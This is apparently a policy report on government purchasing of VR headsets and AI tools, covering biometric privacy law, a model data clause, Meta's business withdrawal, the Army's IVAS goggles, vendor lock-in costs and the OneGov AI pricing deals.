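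By August 2026, a year later, the Connecticut hospitals had fewer options. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Mynd Essentials Virtual Reality Headsets* (2026) announced a plan to buy Mynd headsets for the West Haven hospital from a single source. Software can also limit an agency's choice of headset. The department's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source* (2024) explains that VA had to buy 33 of Meta's Quest 3 headsets by brand name to test a firearm safety course that it and a contractor had built for the Quest 3. VA needed to ask Meta about motion data before the developers chose its headset.

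Other VA hospitals have written terms that help privacy, perhaps without meaning to. The Veterans Health Administration's *Soothe-VR-2001* (2022) lists nine headsets wanted by the hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, which had to work without Wi-Fi and need no annual subscription. A nurse can test the Wi-Fi condition by switching off the router. The hospital also wanted devices that match its existing equipment "to allow for continuity of data collection", so these headsets may well store patient data. The hospital would still need rules on who can copy the data off the device and when it has to be erased.

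### The NHS framework

NHS Supply Chain, which buys for the health service in England, opened a much larger competition on 10 August 2026. It will create a framework, an approved list of suppliers from which hospitals and other bodies can order for up to four years. The framework does not commit hospitals to buy anything. Its estimated value is £210 million, and Auganix's *NHS Supply Chain Opens Framework Tender* (2026) puts the lot for immersive technology at £40 million.

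In NHS Supply Chain's *Medical Simulations Devices and Technologies* (2026), the immersive lot covers headsets and playback and analysis tools, and a neighbouring lot covers software that tracks trainees' performance, possibly with AI. The NHS therefore intends to buy tools that record how staff behave. The document sets no public terms on motion data, though bidders receive more detailed requirements for each lot through a purchasing portal. The relevant public condition is that suppliers that handle personal data or provide IT systems or devices must have a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate. An outside assessor awards it after testing a company's basic defences, such as firewalls, software updates and access rights. The certificate covers protection against intruders and doesn't limit what the company itself does with the data, so a certified supplier could keep records of every trainee's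 hand movements for ten years.

NHS Supply Chain can use its scoring to reward a quality it cares about. Whitfield (2026) reports in *The NHS's £210 Million Simulation Tender Gives Immersive Training £40 Million* that bids for the immersive lot earn 30% of their marks for supplier capability, 20% for price, 20% for sustainability, 10% for social value and 20% for "Implementation and Adoption". That last criterion does not apply to the lots for manikins and basic task trainers. NHS Supply Chain has not published a reason for including it, but Whitfield connects it to hospitals that bought headsets for a pilot and then left them in a cupboard. Privacy has no separate criterion. Even 5% of the marks for privacy would have given bidders a reason to compete on how soon they delete data.

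Bidding closed on 28 September, and NHS Supply Chain expects to choose suppliers in March 2027 and open the framework in May. Suppliers on the framework must then compete for each order, so a hospital could probably still add a data condition if it fits the framework's terms. But a hospital buying a dozen headsets would have far less leverage than NHS Supply Chain had over the whole framework.

### Headsets in schools

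Schools can consult a 2022 comparison of seven popular headsets by the US nonprofit Common Sense Media. Its lawyers and privacy specialists answered 155 questions about each headset and converted the answers into a score out of 100. Microsoft's HoloLens 2 scored highest, at 75%, but all seven failed the minimum privacy and security requirements for children, according to *New report evaluates privacy policies of virtual reality headsets*. The organisation recommended none of them for children or teenagers.

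Klein (2022), in *VR Devices Collect ‘Intimate’ Data, Lack Privacy Protections. Should Schools Invest?*, an Education Week article on the review, warned that a headset may collect over a million pieces of data during a lesson. That amount is ordinary, since motion tracking alone produces a million numbers in six to fifteen minutes at the usual recording rates. The kind of data matters more than the amount. Common Sense Media's *Privacy of Virtual Reality* lists pupil dilation, facial expression and tiny variations in skin colour among the things headsets can pick up.

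The 2022 scores are no longer a reliable guide for schools. Microsoft has stopped making the HoloLens 2, and in 2023 Meta lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, with accounts that parents manage. Some protections have become more specific. According to a document on Meta's headsets published by the reseller UnboundXR, raw images of the eyes and face never leave the device, and the headset deletes them after processing. But an app can still receive the gaze direction calculated from those images if the user allows it, and a pupil asked to tap "allow" at the start of a lesson is unlikely to refuse.

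The US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 amendments to its children's online privacy rule added biometric identifiers, such as gait patterns and voiceprints, to the definition of personal information. Companies had until April 2026 to comply. The definition covers biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise someone automatically, even if the company has no plans to use them that way. The rule protects only children under 13, so it leaves out most secondary-school pupils.

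### Where the legal definitions stop

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that comes from specific technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Article 9 gives such data special protection only when the purpose of processing it is to identify a person uniquely. The UK has kept the same wording, so it also applies to the NHS.

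A supplier might store a year of trainees' hand movements to improve its software. Article 9's biometric rule probably would not apply, because the supplier is not trying to identify anyone, even though a model of the kind described in the previous section could identify individuals from the same files. The rule would begin to apply when the supplier ran such a model. By then the recordings would have existed for a year, perhaps on the servers of several companies.

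Motion data linked to a person is personal data under the GDPR, so the supplier needs a lawful basis and a defined purpose, and may not keep the data longer than that purpose requires. Recordings from a physiotherapy session are health data, which Article 9 protects whatever the supplier's purpose. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can count as sensitive, so a supplier that inferred illness from tremor would struggle to argue that it held only movement coordinates. The clearest gap in protection is in staff training, where no one is a patient and the supplier can describe its purpose as product improvement.

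The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, including data that cannot identify a person. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions from such data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital can therefore use a headset to monitor fear during exposure therapy, but an employer cannot use one to score its clerks' anxiety in a customer-service exercise.

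It is less clear how the ban treats states such as confusion and hesitation, which researchers have inferred from head and hand motion. The Act's recitals list emotions such as anger, shame and satisfaction and exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, but hesitation is in neither list. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the ban fairly broadly and treat systems that infer students' interest and attention as prohibited. They allow emotion recognition in role-play training if the results cannot affect a person's assessment or certification. An agency can avoid this uncertainty by listing in the contract the states that the supplier may not infer.

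Illinois has one of the toughest American biometric laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a biometric identifier and to publish a deletion schedule, and it forbids them to sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. But the Act defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. That definition might cover a camera's tracking of bare hands, but almost certainly not the position of a handheld controller.

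The Act also exempts state and local agencies, and their contractors while working for them. If an Illinois city buys headsets to train its bus drivers, a driver may be unable to sue the supplier under the Act, even for taking a voiceprint without authorisation, so the contract has to provide that protection.

### A worked clause for 500 training headsets

For example, a public body might buy 500 headsets to train staff in emergency procedures. The only data that would need to leave each headset is a record of whether the trainee has completed each step and the sound of group exercises. The table sets out the core of a clause that the buyer could attach to the contract.

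| Data stream | Permitted purpose | Place of processing | Retention limit | Banned re-identification and resale | Test that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and hand motion | Drawing the scene and scoring the exercise | Headset; only scores go to the buyer's server | Raw motion until the session ends, scores for 12 months | Matching a trainee to any other recording; selling motion or scores | Read the decrypted traffic and compare every field with the agreed list |
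| Eye tracking | Sharpening the image where the wearer looks | Headset | A few seconds | Matching gaze between sessions; selling gaze data or anything inferred from it | Run a test app that requests gaze data, which should receive none |
| Room scans | Warning the wearer about walls and furniture | Headset | End of the training day | Linking a scan to a person or address; selling scans | Scan a room, then sign in on a second headset and see whether the map appears |
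| Voice | Spoken commands and conversation between trainees | Headset for commands, buyer's server for conversation | No recording | Making voiceprints; selling audio or transcripts | Speak an invented phrase, then search the supplier's stored files for it |

A separate sentence should forbid the supplier to infer emotion, attention, health or fitness for the job from any data stream, or to train other products on the data. The bans also apply to the software developer and the headset's manufacturer. They override any terms that a trainee accepts when first switching on the device, so that employees cannot waive the buyer's conditions by accepting those terms.

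The agreed list of fields is the main protection for motion data because it keeps permitted uploads small. If the list allows a trainee number, a date and 20 step results, they fit easily into 1 kilobyte. Under a 1-kilobyte limit, even one motion reading a second stands out, since a 20-minute session takes about 86 kilobytes. A 10-kilobyte limit would be too generous, because it leaves room for a reading roughly every nine seconds. A supplier could still save up small amounts of data and send them later, so the tester should leave some headsets connected overnight.

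Some tests prove more than others. If the room map appears on a second headset, the supplier has copied it to a server, but if it does not appear, the server may still hold a copy. The gaze test shows what an ordinary app can obtain, but little about the manufacturer's own software. A supplier that secretly recorded speech could also leave the recording out of a data export, so an auditor should search the supplier's systems for the invented phrase. To test retention, the buyer can enrol a few decoy trainees and have the auditor look for their records after the deletion deadline.

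The buyer does not have to inspect all 500 headsets. Software behaves much the same on every device with the same version and settings, so one careful test per version covers most of the risk. To find individual headsets with wrong settings, the buyer needs to check a random sample. If 25 of the 500 have eye tracking switched on by mistake, checking 30 headsets gives about an 80% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 56 gives a 95% chance.

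The buyer's leverage depends on what it asks for. At an assumed $500 each, 500 headsets cost $250,000, which will not persuade a large manufacturer to redesign its operating system. An order of that size may be enough to get a specialist training company to change its own software. The buyer may also be able to choose a manufacturer that already offers an offline mode over one that does not. If few suppliers offer such a mode, the buyer should give extra points for it when scoring bids instead of requiring it.

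The clause is hardest to enforce when the software is updated, because a headset that passed the tests in March can behave differently in April. The buyer could block every new version until it has repeated the tests, but the headsets would go without security fixes in the meantime. The contract can reduce this problem by requiring the supplier to issue security fixes separately from new features and to give 30 days' notice of any change in the data the device collects.

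## Headset programmes after the supplier withdrew

The clause for 500 training headsets relies on the manufacturer continuing to sell to organisations and support its products. But Microsoft handed its contract for the US Army's combat goggles to another company in April 2025, and Meta ended business sales of its Quest headsets in February 2026. The Army has far more bargaining power than a school or hospital, so comparing the two cases gives some idea of how much a buyer's size matters when a supplier wants to leave.

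### What Meta's managed service does

Setting up hundreds of headsets by hand is impractical. Meta Horizon managed services lets an administrator enrol Quest headsets, choose which apps appear on them and erase a lost device remotely. The administrator can also delay system updates by up to 30 days, according to a white paper for schools by Meta (2025). A buyer could use that time to repeat its privacy tests on each new version.

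Administrators must first enrol every Quest through Meta, whether they manage it in Meta's own control panel or in another company's software, such as ArborXR or ManageXR. In individual mode, one person uses the headset with an account that the organisation manages. In shared mode, anyone can use the headset and sees only the apps the administrator has chosen. Meta used to charge $15 a month per headset for individual mode and $24 for shared mode, on top of the normal price of the headset, according to UploadVR's *Meta Is Shutting Down Its Quest For Business Program* (2026).

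In January 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would stop selling the service and the business versions of the Quest on 20 February to concentrate on consumer products. Licences became free that day, and Meta promised to support the service for the Quest 3 and Quest 3S until 4 January 2030. UploadVR reported that Meta would take no new customers, but the announcement included a sign-up address for free licences, and Meta's website also offers them in its notice that the service is no longer for sale.

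Companies that sell management software told their customers that little would change. In *Meta Horizon Managed Services Will Be Free Starting Feb 20, 2026*, Heagy (2026) called the news a "net positive" for ManageXR's customers, who keep the same features and no longer pay Meta. In *Changes to Meta Horizon Managed Services*, Nathan Sales told ArborXR's customers that their current programmes were unaffected.

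That is accurate for the next few years. Enrolment works as before, and a hospital can enrol a headset bought in an ordinary shop. But ArborXR's *A Practical Guide to the Meta HMS Changes for XR Teams* (2026) calls the service an end-of-life product, with no new features and no commitment after 2030. ArborXR now advises organisations that want a stable programme to look at other makers, such as Pico. Both software companies rely on Meta for enrolment and compete with its free control panel, so they have reasons to reassure their customers and to steer them away from Meta's tool.

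### What institutions lost

According to ArborXR, the business and consumer versions of the Quest were physically identical, and Meta told them apart by serial number. Organisations that bought the business version were paying for a longer warranty and better support. Meta's *Extended Product Warranty for Certain Commercial Products* (2024) covered headsets labelled "Work" or "EDU" for three years if they came from an authorised business reseller. A Quest bought today has a one-year consumer warranty. Some resellers offer longer cover, but Meta does not guarantee it.

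In early 2025, Meta launched an education version of the business programme that depended on the managed service, according to heise online's *Meta Quest* (2026). A school that joined at the start could therefore buy education headsets for only about a year.

Customers that keep the free service have a weak claim to it, because its terms of service (Meta, 2025) let either side end the agreement on 30 days' notice for any reason. The 2030 date comes from an announcement, and although Meta will probably honour it, those terms would give a school little help in enforcing it. The promise does not cover the Quest 2, which the veterans' hospital in Biloxi planned to use, although Heagy expects ManageXR to keep supporting that model. It also would not cover the new headset that Meta has postponed until 2027.

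Free licences also reduce what a customer can claim if something goes wrong. For most claims, the terms limit Meta's liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $10,000 if it paid nothing. An organisation with 500 headsets in shared mode would have paid $144,000 a year at the old list price, so after a year of free licences its maximum claim falls from that amount to $10,000. The terms exclude compensation for lost data or interrupted business, whatever the customer paid.

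### Which privacy terms apply to a headset

Data protection depends on whether the organisation enrols the headset and how people log in. Within the managed service, Meta may use "Customer Data" only to provide, improve and secure the service, send bills and obey the law. Meta acts here largely as a processor, the EU's term for a body that handles personal data on another's instructions. But in the white paper, Customer Data means what the organisation and its users submit through the administrators' control panel and the account centre. That definition would exclude a trainee's hand movements inside an app.

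Usage logs and diagnostics are "Service Data", which Meta may use to develop and market its own products under its general privacy policy. Under EU law, a company that decides its own purposes for using data is normally a controller with its own legal duties, and the customer cannot simply instruct it to stop.

In individual mode, each user also creates a profile, which records how they interact with games and apps and is governed by Meta's consumer terms. Meta does not use data from managed accounts to personalise advertising, and users cannot link those accounts to Facebook or Instagram. However, Meta's privacy policy for virtual reality, as saved by the campaign group Fairplay (2025), allows Meta to share certain account information with the organisation that manages the account, such as an employer. Shared mode without accounts avoids much of this data collection and sharing, so it is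 usually the better choice for training.

An organisation that uses Quest headsets without enrolling them has less protection. Meta's commercial terms (2025) apply the company's consumer privacy policies to such use and require the buyer to tell staff so. Public bodies get the same rights as other customers and must negotiate directly with Meta for anything more. Customers also agree not to use the product in any way that would impose additional legal requirements on Meta, which is hard to reconcile with the purchase conditions described in the previous section. A school that now buys its headsets from a shop can't negotiate better terms there, because the shop can't change Meta's terms.

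Hospitals were in a weak position even before the withdrawal. The managed service's February 2025 terms prohibit customers from submitting information that the law requires them to safeguard, and customers acknowledge that the service does not comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Meta also disclaims responsibility for use in hospital care. A hospital therefore has to rely on the app's developer to keep patient records out of Meta's systems. Meta has not said what will replace the managed service after January 2030, and the consumer policies could then be the only ones that apply.

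### The Army's goggles and their tests

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, was a set of combat goggles based on Microsoft's HoloLens, a mixed-reality headset for businesses. It displayed night vision, navigation aids and a picture from the soldier's weapon sight over the wearer's view.

The contract allowed the Army to spend up to about $22 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) dates the award to November 2018, while *Army hopeful troubled headset program is finally looking up*, published by the military training trade association NTSA, dates it to March 2021. The later date fits the production contract better, because the Pentagon approved the move from prototypes to production only in December 2020. The Army planned to buy 121,500 sets but could hold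 back later orders if the first ones disappointed.

In December 2020 the Pentagon allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 sets, but required it to fix the faults found in earlier tests and verify the corrections before issuing the goggles. The main trial took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in mid-2022, under a plan approved by the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also fired on three ranges, by day and by night, with both IVAS and their usual equipment.

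The company did better on its missions with its usual equipment than with IVAS. On the range where soldiers advanced in pairs, they hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them when they wore IVAS. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, nausea, eyestrain or neck strain. Of the soldiers who felt discomfort, more than 80% did so within three hours (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

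The comparison was small, with one company and a single mission in ordinary equipment. DOT&E judged the trial adequate for assessing performance in the field, but said a year later that it could not reach an overall verdict on effectiveness because the tested version did not represent the production model. Some results were favourable. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that whole-system failures had become rarer, that soldiers found the goggles useful for navigation, and that DOT&E's director, Nickolas Guertin, recommended improving the device before widespread use instead of abandoning it.

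### Warnings from auditors and limits from Congress

The Army had collected soldiers' opinions throughout development but never set a minimum level of acceptance. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022), published shortly before the trial, warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on goggles that soldiers might not want to use. The Inspector General recommended that the programme define a minimum before its next test. The Army partly agreed, but asked to replace "define" with "explain". The Inspector General refused, since an explanation need not contain a measurable threshold. The Army called the warning of waste "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*.

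Congress froze $350 million of the 2022 purchasing budget until the Army had completed its operational test and briefed the committees that control spending. It later refused a request for about $400 million to buy up to 6,900 more headsets but paid for work on an improved version, according to TechYes' *Congress says the Army can't spend $400 million buying Microsoft HoloLens headsets*, which cites Bloomberg. The Army still bought the first 10,000 headsets, half in 2022 and half in 2023.

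### The redesign and Microsoft's exit

Microsoft used the money to make the first version more reliable and give the second, IVAS 1.1, a better low-light sensor. For IVAS 1.2 it redesigned the display and narrowed the field of view from 70 to 60 degrees. Two infantry squads tried this version in August 2024, and DOT&E expected an operational assessment in 2025. The Army asked Congress for $255 million to buy 3,162 of the new displays, or about $80,600 each.

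By then Microsoft had stopped making the HoloLens 2, its commercial version of the technology. In February 2025 it asked the Army to let Anduril, a defence technology company already partnered with it on IVAS, take over the contract. According to DOT&E, the Army agreed in April, cancelled the assessment planned for that month and decided not to test, produce or field any version of IVAS.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) estimates the programme's cost at $1.8 billion. Nearly 10,000 sets are going into storage, at about $180,000 each including development. According to GAO's later annual assessment, quoted in Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026), the redesign did not adequately address the weight on soldiers' helmets or the poor performance in low light. The Army disagrees. Its spokesperson said in Task & Purpose's *The Army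 bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* that IVAS 1.2 had improved enough in low light and reliability but was "unaffordable to produce at scale". The cancelled assessment would have helped to settle this disagreement.

The Army has started again under the name Soldier Borne Mission Command. This time it is paying two companies, Anduril ($159 million) and the start-up Rivet ($195 million), to build prototypes over 18 months. Soldiers use the roughly 400 IVAS 1.2 prototypes as stand-ins, including on patrols at the Mexican border. Anduril will get feedback from brigades throughout development, and the House Armed Services Committee wants a closer look at the programme to avoid repeating the mistakes of IVAS, according to Defense Daily. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could use the headsets to locate US forces, and suggests that Congress could withhold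 money if tests find serious security weaknesses.

### What the Army could do that a school cannot

The Army could run its own trials, hold back orders and pay for a redesign. It also had a say in Microsoft's departure, because Microsoft needed permission to transfer the contract. Anduril says its new system draws on 260,000 hours of soldiers' feedback from IVAS, so some of what the Army paid for survived the change of supplier. Meta's commercial terms let it transfer its obligations to another company at any time without asking the customer. A school that dislikes Meta's decision can do little except stop buying Quest headsets.

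The Army used its power late, though. Without a minimum level of acceptance, soldiers' complaints could lead to design changes but could not automatically stop production. The Army decided not to field the first 10,000 sets after it had bought them. The fast purchasing route it was using attracts immature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies.

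Even so, the trials probably prevented a much larger mistake, because the Army stopped at about 8% of the sets it had planned to buy. Soldiers will not have to fight in goggles that made many of them ill, but after seven years of work they have no better ones. The prospect of billions of dollars did not persuade Microsoft to stay, though by 2025 that prospect was distant, since Congress had already refused one large order and the Army had not approved full production.

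A hospital can copy the cheapest part of the Army's process and avoid its main error by setting a pass mark before a pilot begins. For example, it might require that at least 18 of 20 staff complete a half-hour session without nausea. The hospital cannot make a manufacturer redesign a headset that fails, but it can decline to buy 500 of them.

### Where headset lock-in arises

Lock-in affects headsets as well as office software, and it has several sources. The first is content. An organisation may have commissioned apps that work only with one maker's tools, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did when it built its firearm safety course for the Quest 3. It may also have bought apps through the maker's store, and those licences rarely transfer to another brand. Under the managed service's terms, the customer also bears the risk of losing apps because of settings it chose.

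Device management software, such as ArborXR's, is a second source. It works with several brands, so an organisation can keep the same groups and rules when it changes headsets. But it can manage a Quest only through Meta's enrolment system, much as companies enrol iPhones through Apple. ArborXR expects Meta to find some replacement for that system after 2030 if Meta still sells Quests, but has no guarantee.

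Changing suppliers is easier if the organisation creates accounts from its own staff directory, because it can use the same directory with the next supplier. Profiles, avatars and purchases that belong to a Meta account do not transfer to the new supplier.

Stored data is the most urgent problem at the end of a contract. Meta promises to delete Customer Data promptly after the agreement ends, which is good for privacy, but it provides no archive and leaves backups to the customer. A hospital that gets 30 days' notice and has never exported its data must learn how within that time. The app's developer often holds the training scores instead, under a separate contract that may have no exit terms.

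### What OpenXR makes portable

OpenXR is a free technical standard that the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, first released in 2019. Before it existed, developers generally had to write separate code for each family of headsets. With OpenXR, an app sends its requests in a common format to software called a runtime, which usually comes from the headset's maker. For each frame, the app gets a prediction from the runtime of where the wearer's eyes will be when the picture appears, draws an image for each eye, and returns both for display. For controls, the developer defines an action, such as gripping a fire hose, and suggests a button for it on each type of controller. The runtime then notifies the app when the wearer performs that action.

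Meta, Pico, HTC and Varjo all support the standard, so a developer can move an app that uses only its core features between their headsets with modest changes. The developer still has to build and test a version for each device, partly because a slower processor may not render images fast enough. Eye tracking, room mapping and similar features depend on optional extensions. Some work across brands and others work only on one manufacturer's headsets, so an app that uses Meta's own extensions will need new code to run on other manufacturers' headsets.

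The OpenXR standard covers only the connection between the app and the headset, not store licences, management settings, accounts or training records. It also does not limit what an app does with motion data, so a contract for an app that uses it still needs a privacy clause. A supplier's statement that its product "supports OpenXR" does not prove that the product will run on another headset, so the buyer can ask the developer to run the app on headsets from two manufacturers before accepting it.

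### A switching-cost sum for 500 headsets

Suppose a public body buys 500 Quest headsets in January 2028 and has to replace them in January 2030, when Meta's support ends. The calculation below assumes that the headsets would otherwise have lasted four years and that the body cannot manage them without Meta's service, which may be too pessimistic. All prices and hours are illustrative assumptions, and the last column includes only costs caused by the switch.

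| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unused life of the old headsets | $500 each, two of four years left, no resale value | $125,000 |
| Moving custom apps | Five apps that use OpenXR, $20,000 each | $100,000 |
| Buying store apps again | $100 per headset | $50,000 |
| Setting up the new headsets | One hour each, at $50 an hour | $25,000 |
| Retraining instructors | 100 people for four hours, at $50 an hour | $20,000 |
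| Repeating security and privacy tests | 200 hours at $100 an hour | $20,000 |
| Exporting records and confirming deletion | 80 hours at $100 an hour | $8,000 |
| Total | | $348,000 |

The total is about $700 per headset, more than the price of a new one. Nearly two-thirds of it is for things other than hardware. If Meta made its terms worse before 2030, leaving would save the body money only if the new terms cost it more than $348,000, so lock-in weakens its bargaining position.

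The total depends heavily on the cost of moving the apps and on when the body buys its headsets. If the developer had relied on one manufacturer's tools and each app cost $60,000 to move, the total would rise to $548,000. If the body had bought its headsets in January 2026, they would be due for replacement when support ended, and the total would fall to $223,000. Each year of delay after that date would add $62,500.

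An organisation that already owns Quest headsets can reasonably keep them until they wear out, as long as it backs up its records and avoids large new orders that would outlast Meta's support. At the old list price for shared mode, free licences from February 2026 to January 2030 save a 500-headset customer about $558,000. The shorter warranty costs much less. If 5% of the headsets fail in each of the second and third years, replacing them costs $25,000.

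The body has more influence over its app developer than over Meta, because a developer that depends on the contract has a reason to accept conditions that Meta would ignore. The body can require the developer to use OpenXR's core features wherever possible, export training records in a common format and hand over a copy of the source code, so that another company can adapt the apps if the developer also withdraws. In this example, having apps that are easy to move saves $200,000, or 80% of what the headsets cost.

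## Free and one-dollar software offers to the US government

A public body that pays its app developer can withhold money when the developer breaks a privacy term, but an agency that gets its software free or for a dollar has almost nothing to withhold. Its switching costs still build up as they would under a paid contract. Microsoft made US agencies such an offer in 2021, and the leading AI developers began doing the same in 2025.

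### Microsoft's security upgrades

Microsoft's offer followed the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in late 2020. Russian state hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from federal agencies. Members of Congress complained that Microsoft reserved its advanced security tools for its most expensive government licence, the G5, while many federal employees had the cheaper G3. The White House wanted Microsoft to include the tools in agencies' existing licences. A Microsoft executive told ProPublica, which investigated the deals in 2024, that giving the tools away permanently was a nonstarter.

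Microsoft offered the G5 security upgrade free for up to a year. At a White House summit in August 2021, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also pledged $150 million in technical services. Microsoft's consultants would work inside the agencies, installing the tools and training staff to use them. Fewer agencies than the company expected had taken up its recent free trial of a single logging tool.

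The free period ended when agencies renewed their agreements in 2022 and 2023. Former salespeople told ProPublica that every Defense Department customer that had accepted the offer, including all the military branches, then began paying for the G5. Many civilian agencies upgraded too. The G5's retail price is nearly 60% higher than the G3's, although large customers may not pay retail prices.

Leaving would have meant installing another company's tools and retraining staff. Many agencies would also have had to buy rival products again, because Microsoft's salespeople had advised them to save money by dropping products that the G5 made redundant. Microsoft internally called this the "take-out" strategy. Two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica that they lost federal business as a result.

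ProPublica relied on eight former Microsoft employees, most of them anonymous, and the one it quotes most often by name now works for Trellix. Microsoft says that customers kept the upgrades because they worked well and that nothing guaranteed a renewal. The Defense Department says it tested several vendors' products, but declined to name them. Renewals alone don't show whether customers stayed because the product was good or because it was hard to leave. Microsoft had, however, tried for years to sell the G5 to these customers with little success. It attributes the change to the SolarWinds hack, which it says showed agencies that their existing security was inadequate.

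### Was the offer a gift?

Federal purchasing rules forbid officials to accept anything of value from a company that has or wants government business. The ban usually concerns meals and sports tickets. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that it could also cover the upgrades, though he knew of no earlier case that applied it this way. He compared the offer to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope that the agency would then buy the cars.

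Microsoft signed agreements stating that it would receive no payment for the consultants, which the law allows. It treated the software as a "100% discount" on existing contracts and says that contract teams on both sides reviewed the deals. Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, saw a more serious problem in a dominant company making its product hard to leave before rivals had a chance to compete.

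Microsoft first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust concerns. It withdrew that statement after Tim Wu, a presidential adviser when Microsoft made the offer, described the review as a short phone call in which he approved nothing. No court has ruled on either question. The agencies got better protection quickly but ended up paying extra for tools that the White House had wanted included as standard. In June 2024 Microsoft offered rural hospitals a similar package, free for one year.

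### AI for a dollar or less

OneGov is a GSA programme that negotiates prices with technology manufacturers for the whole government. On 6 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 each. Six days later, GSA announced that Anthropic would supply its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1. Google priced Gemini at $0.47. In late September, xAI priced Grok at $0.42 per organisation, which GSA called the lowest price and longest term so far. In a 2026 follow-up, ProPublica compared these prices with Microsoft's offer and advised agencies to be wary of free offers.

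By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). OpenAI counted just over a million actual users, including those in state and local governments.

The early offers lasted about a year. Under the terms published by Carahsoft, the reseller for the Claude deal, access was to end after 10 August 2026. The deadline later moved to 30 September and then to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Agencies had little information to plan with in the meantime. In August, Google's reseller page listed only a requirement to renew at a price per user, and Anthropic's reseller page did not give the next price.

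The replacement terms came shortly before the old ones expired. GSA (2026) announced OpenAI's on 10 September, 20 days before the old terms ended, and Anthropic's came on 27 October, four days before its deadline. GSA's own AI platform, USAi, had also been free, but in September it began charging a platform fee plus usage costs, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

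The table shows the prices that GSA listed on 25 November 2026 in GSA's *Buy SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the administration now uses for AI.)

| Product | Price | Ends | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage | December 2028 | Federal, state, local and tribal |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage | January 2029 | Federal, state, local and tribal |
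| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and that use by federal civilian agencies rose roughly 20-fold within a year.

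### From a flat dollar to a meter

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, with no minimum purchase. The analyst firm Gartner warns that these bills are hard to predict because vendors do not clearly explain how they count tokens, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Forrester, another analyst firm, adds that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

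For example, suppose a department has 10,000 users and pays an assumed discounted price of $2.50 per million tokens. If 9,500 of them use a million tokens each per month, their usage costs $23,750 a month. If the other 500 run AI agents that use 100 million tokens each, their usage costs $125,000 a month. The total is about $1.8 million a year, up from one dollar, and 5% of the users account for 84% of it.

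Discounts also depend on the list price, which the supplier sets. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists some protections from GSA's summary of the deal, including "most-favored pricing", which normally entitles a buyer to a price at least as good as comparable customers get. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two will review progress after a year.

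Metered pricing restores some of the leverage an agency lacks when it pays a supplier only a dollar. An agency that spends $150,000 a month with no minimum commitment can cut its use, and therefore its payments, the month after a supplier breaks a promise.

### Why a near-zero price weakens later safety demands

Federal rules require less competition for smaller purchases. When the OneGov deals began, buyers could generally place orders of up to $10,000 without seeking competing quotes, and a $1 order falls far below that limit. Buyers therefore did not have to ask rivals how their products handle sensitive data or how often they make serious errors. Security checks still apply, but GSA accepts cloud suppliers that are still seeking FedRAMP authorisation. Microsoft's GCC High spread through the government while it was still seeking that authorisation. A commentary in Tech Policy Press on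 the first AI deals argued that putting speed ahead of safety causes harm sooner.

Federal rules tell contracting officers to guard against "buying in", which means offering a price below cost and expecting to recover the loss later through contract changes or expensive follow-on work. Officers can do this, for instance, by fixing prices for later years at the start. Agencies that accepted the first OneGov offers had no published later price to hold the supplier to.

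Dependence then grows through ordinary use. Staff save instructions and files in a supplier's system, connect it to the agency's documents and learn its quirks. Tillipman calls this behavioural lock-in, because most people stay with a tool that is tiresome to leave even when nothing technical prevents them from switching. She said in a webinar that she would cry if she had to delete her own Claude account and its projects.

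Removing a tool can also create a safety problem. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. An agency that ends a contract over a privacy breach may push some staff towards consumer accounts that no agency contract covers.

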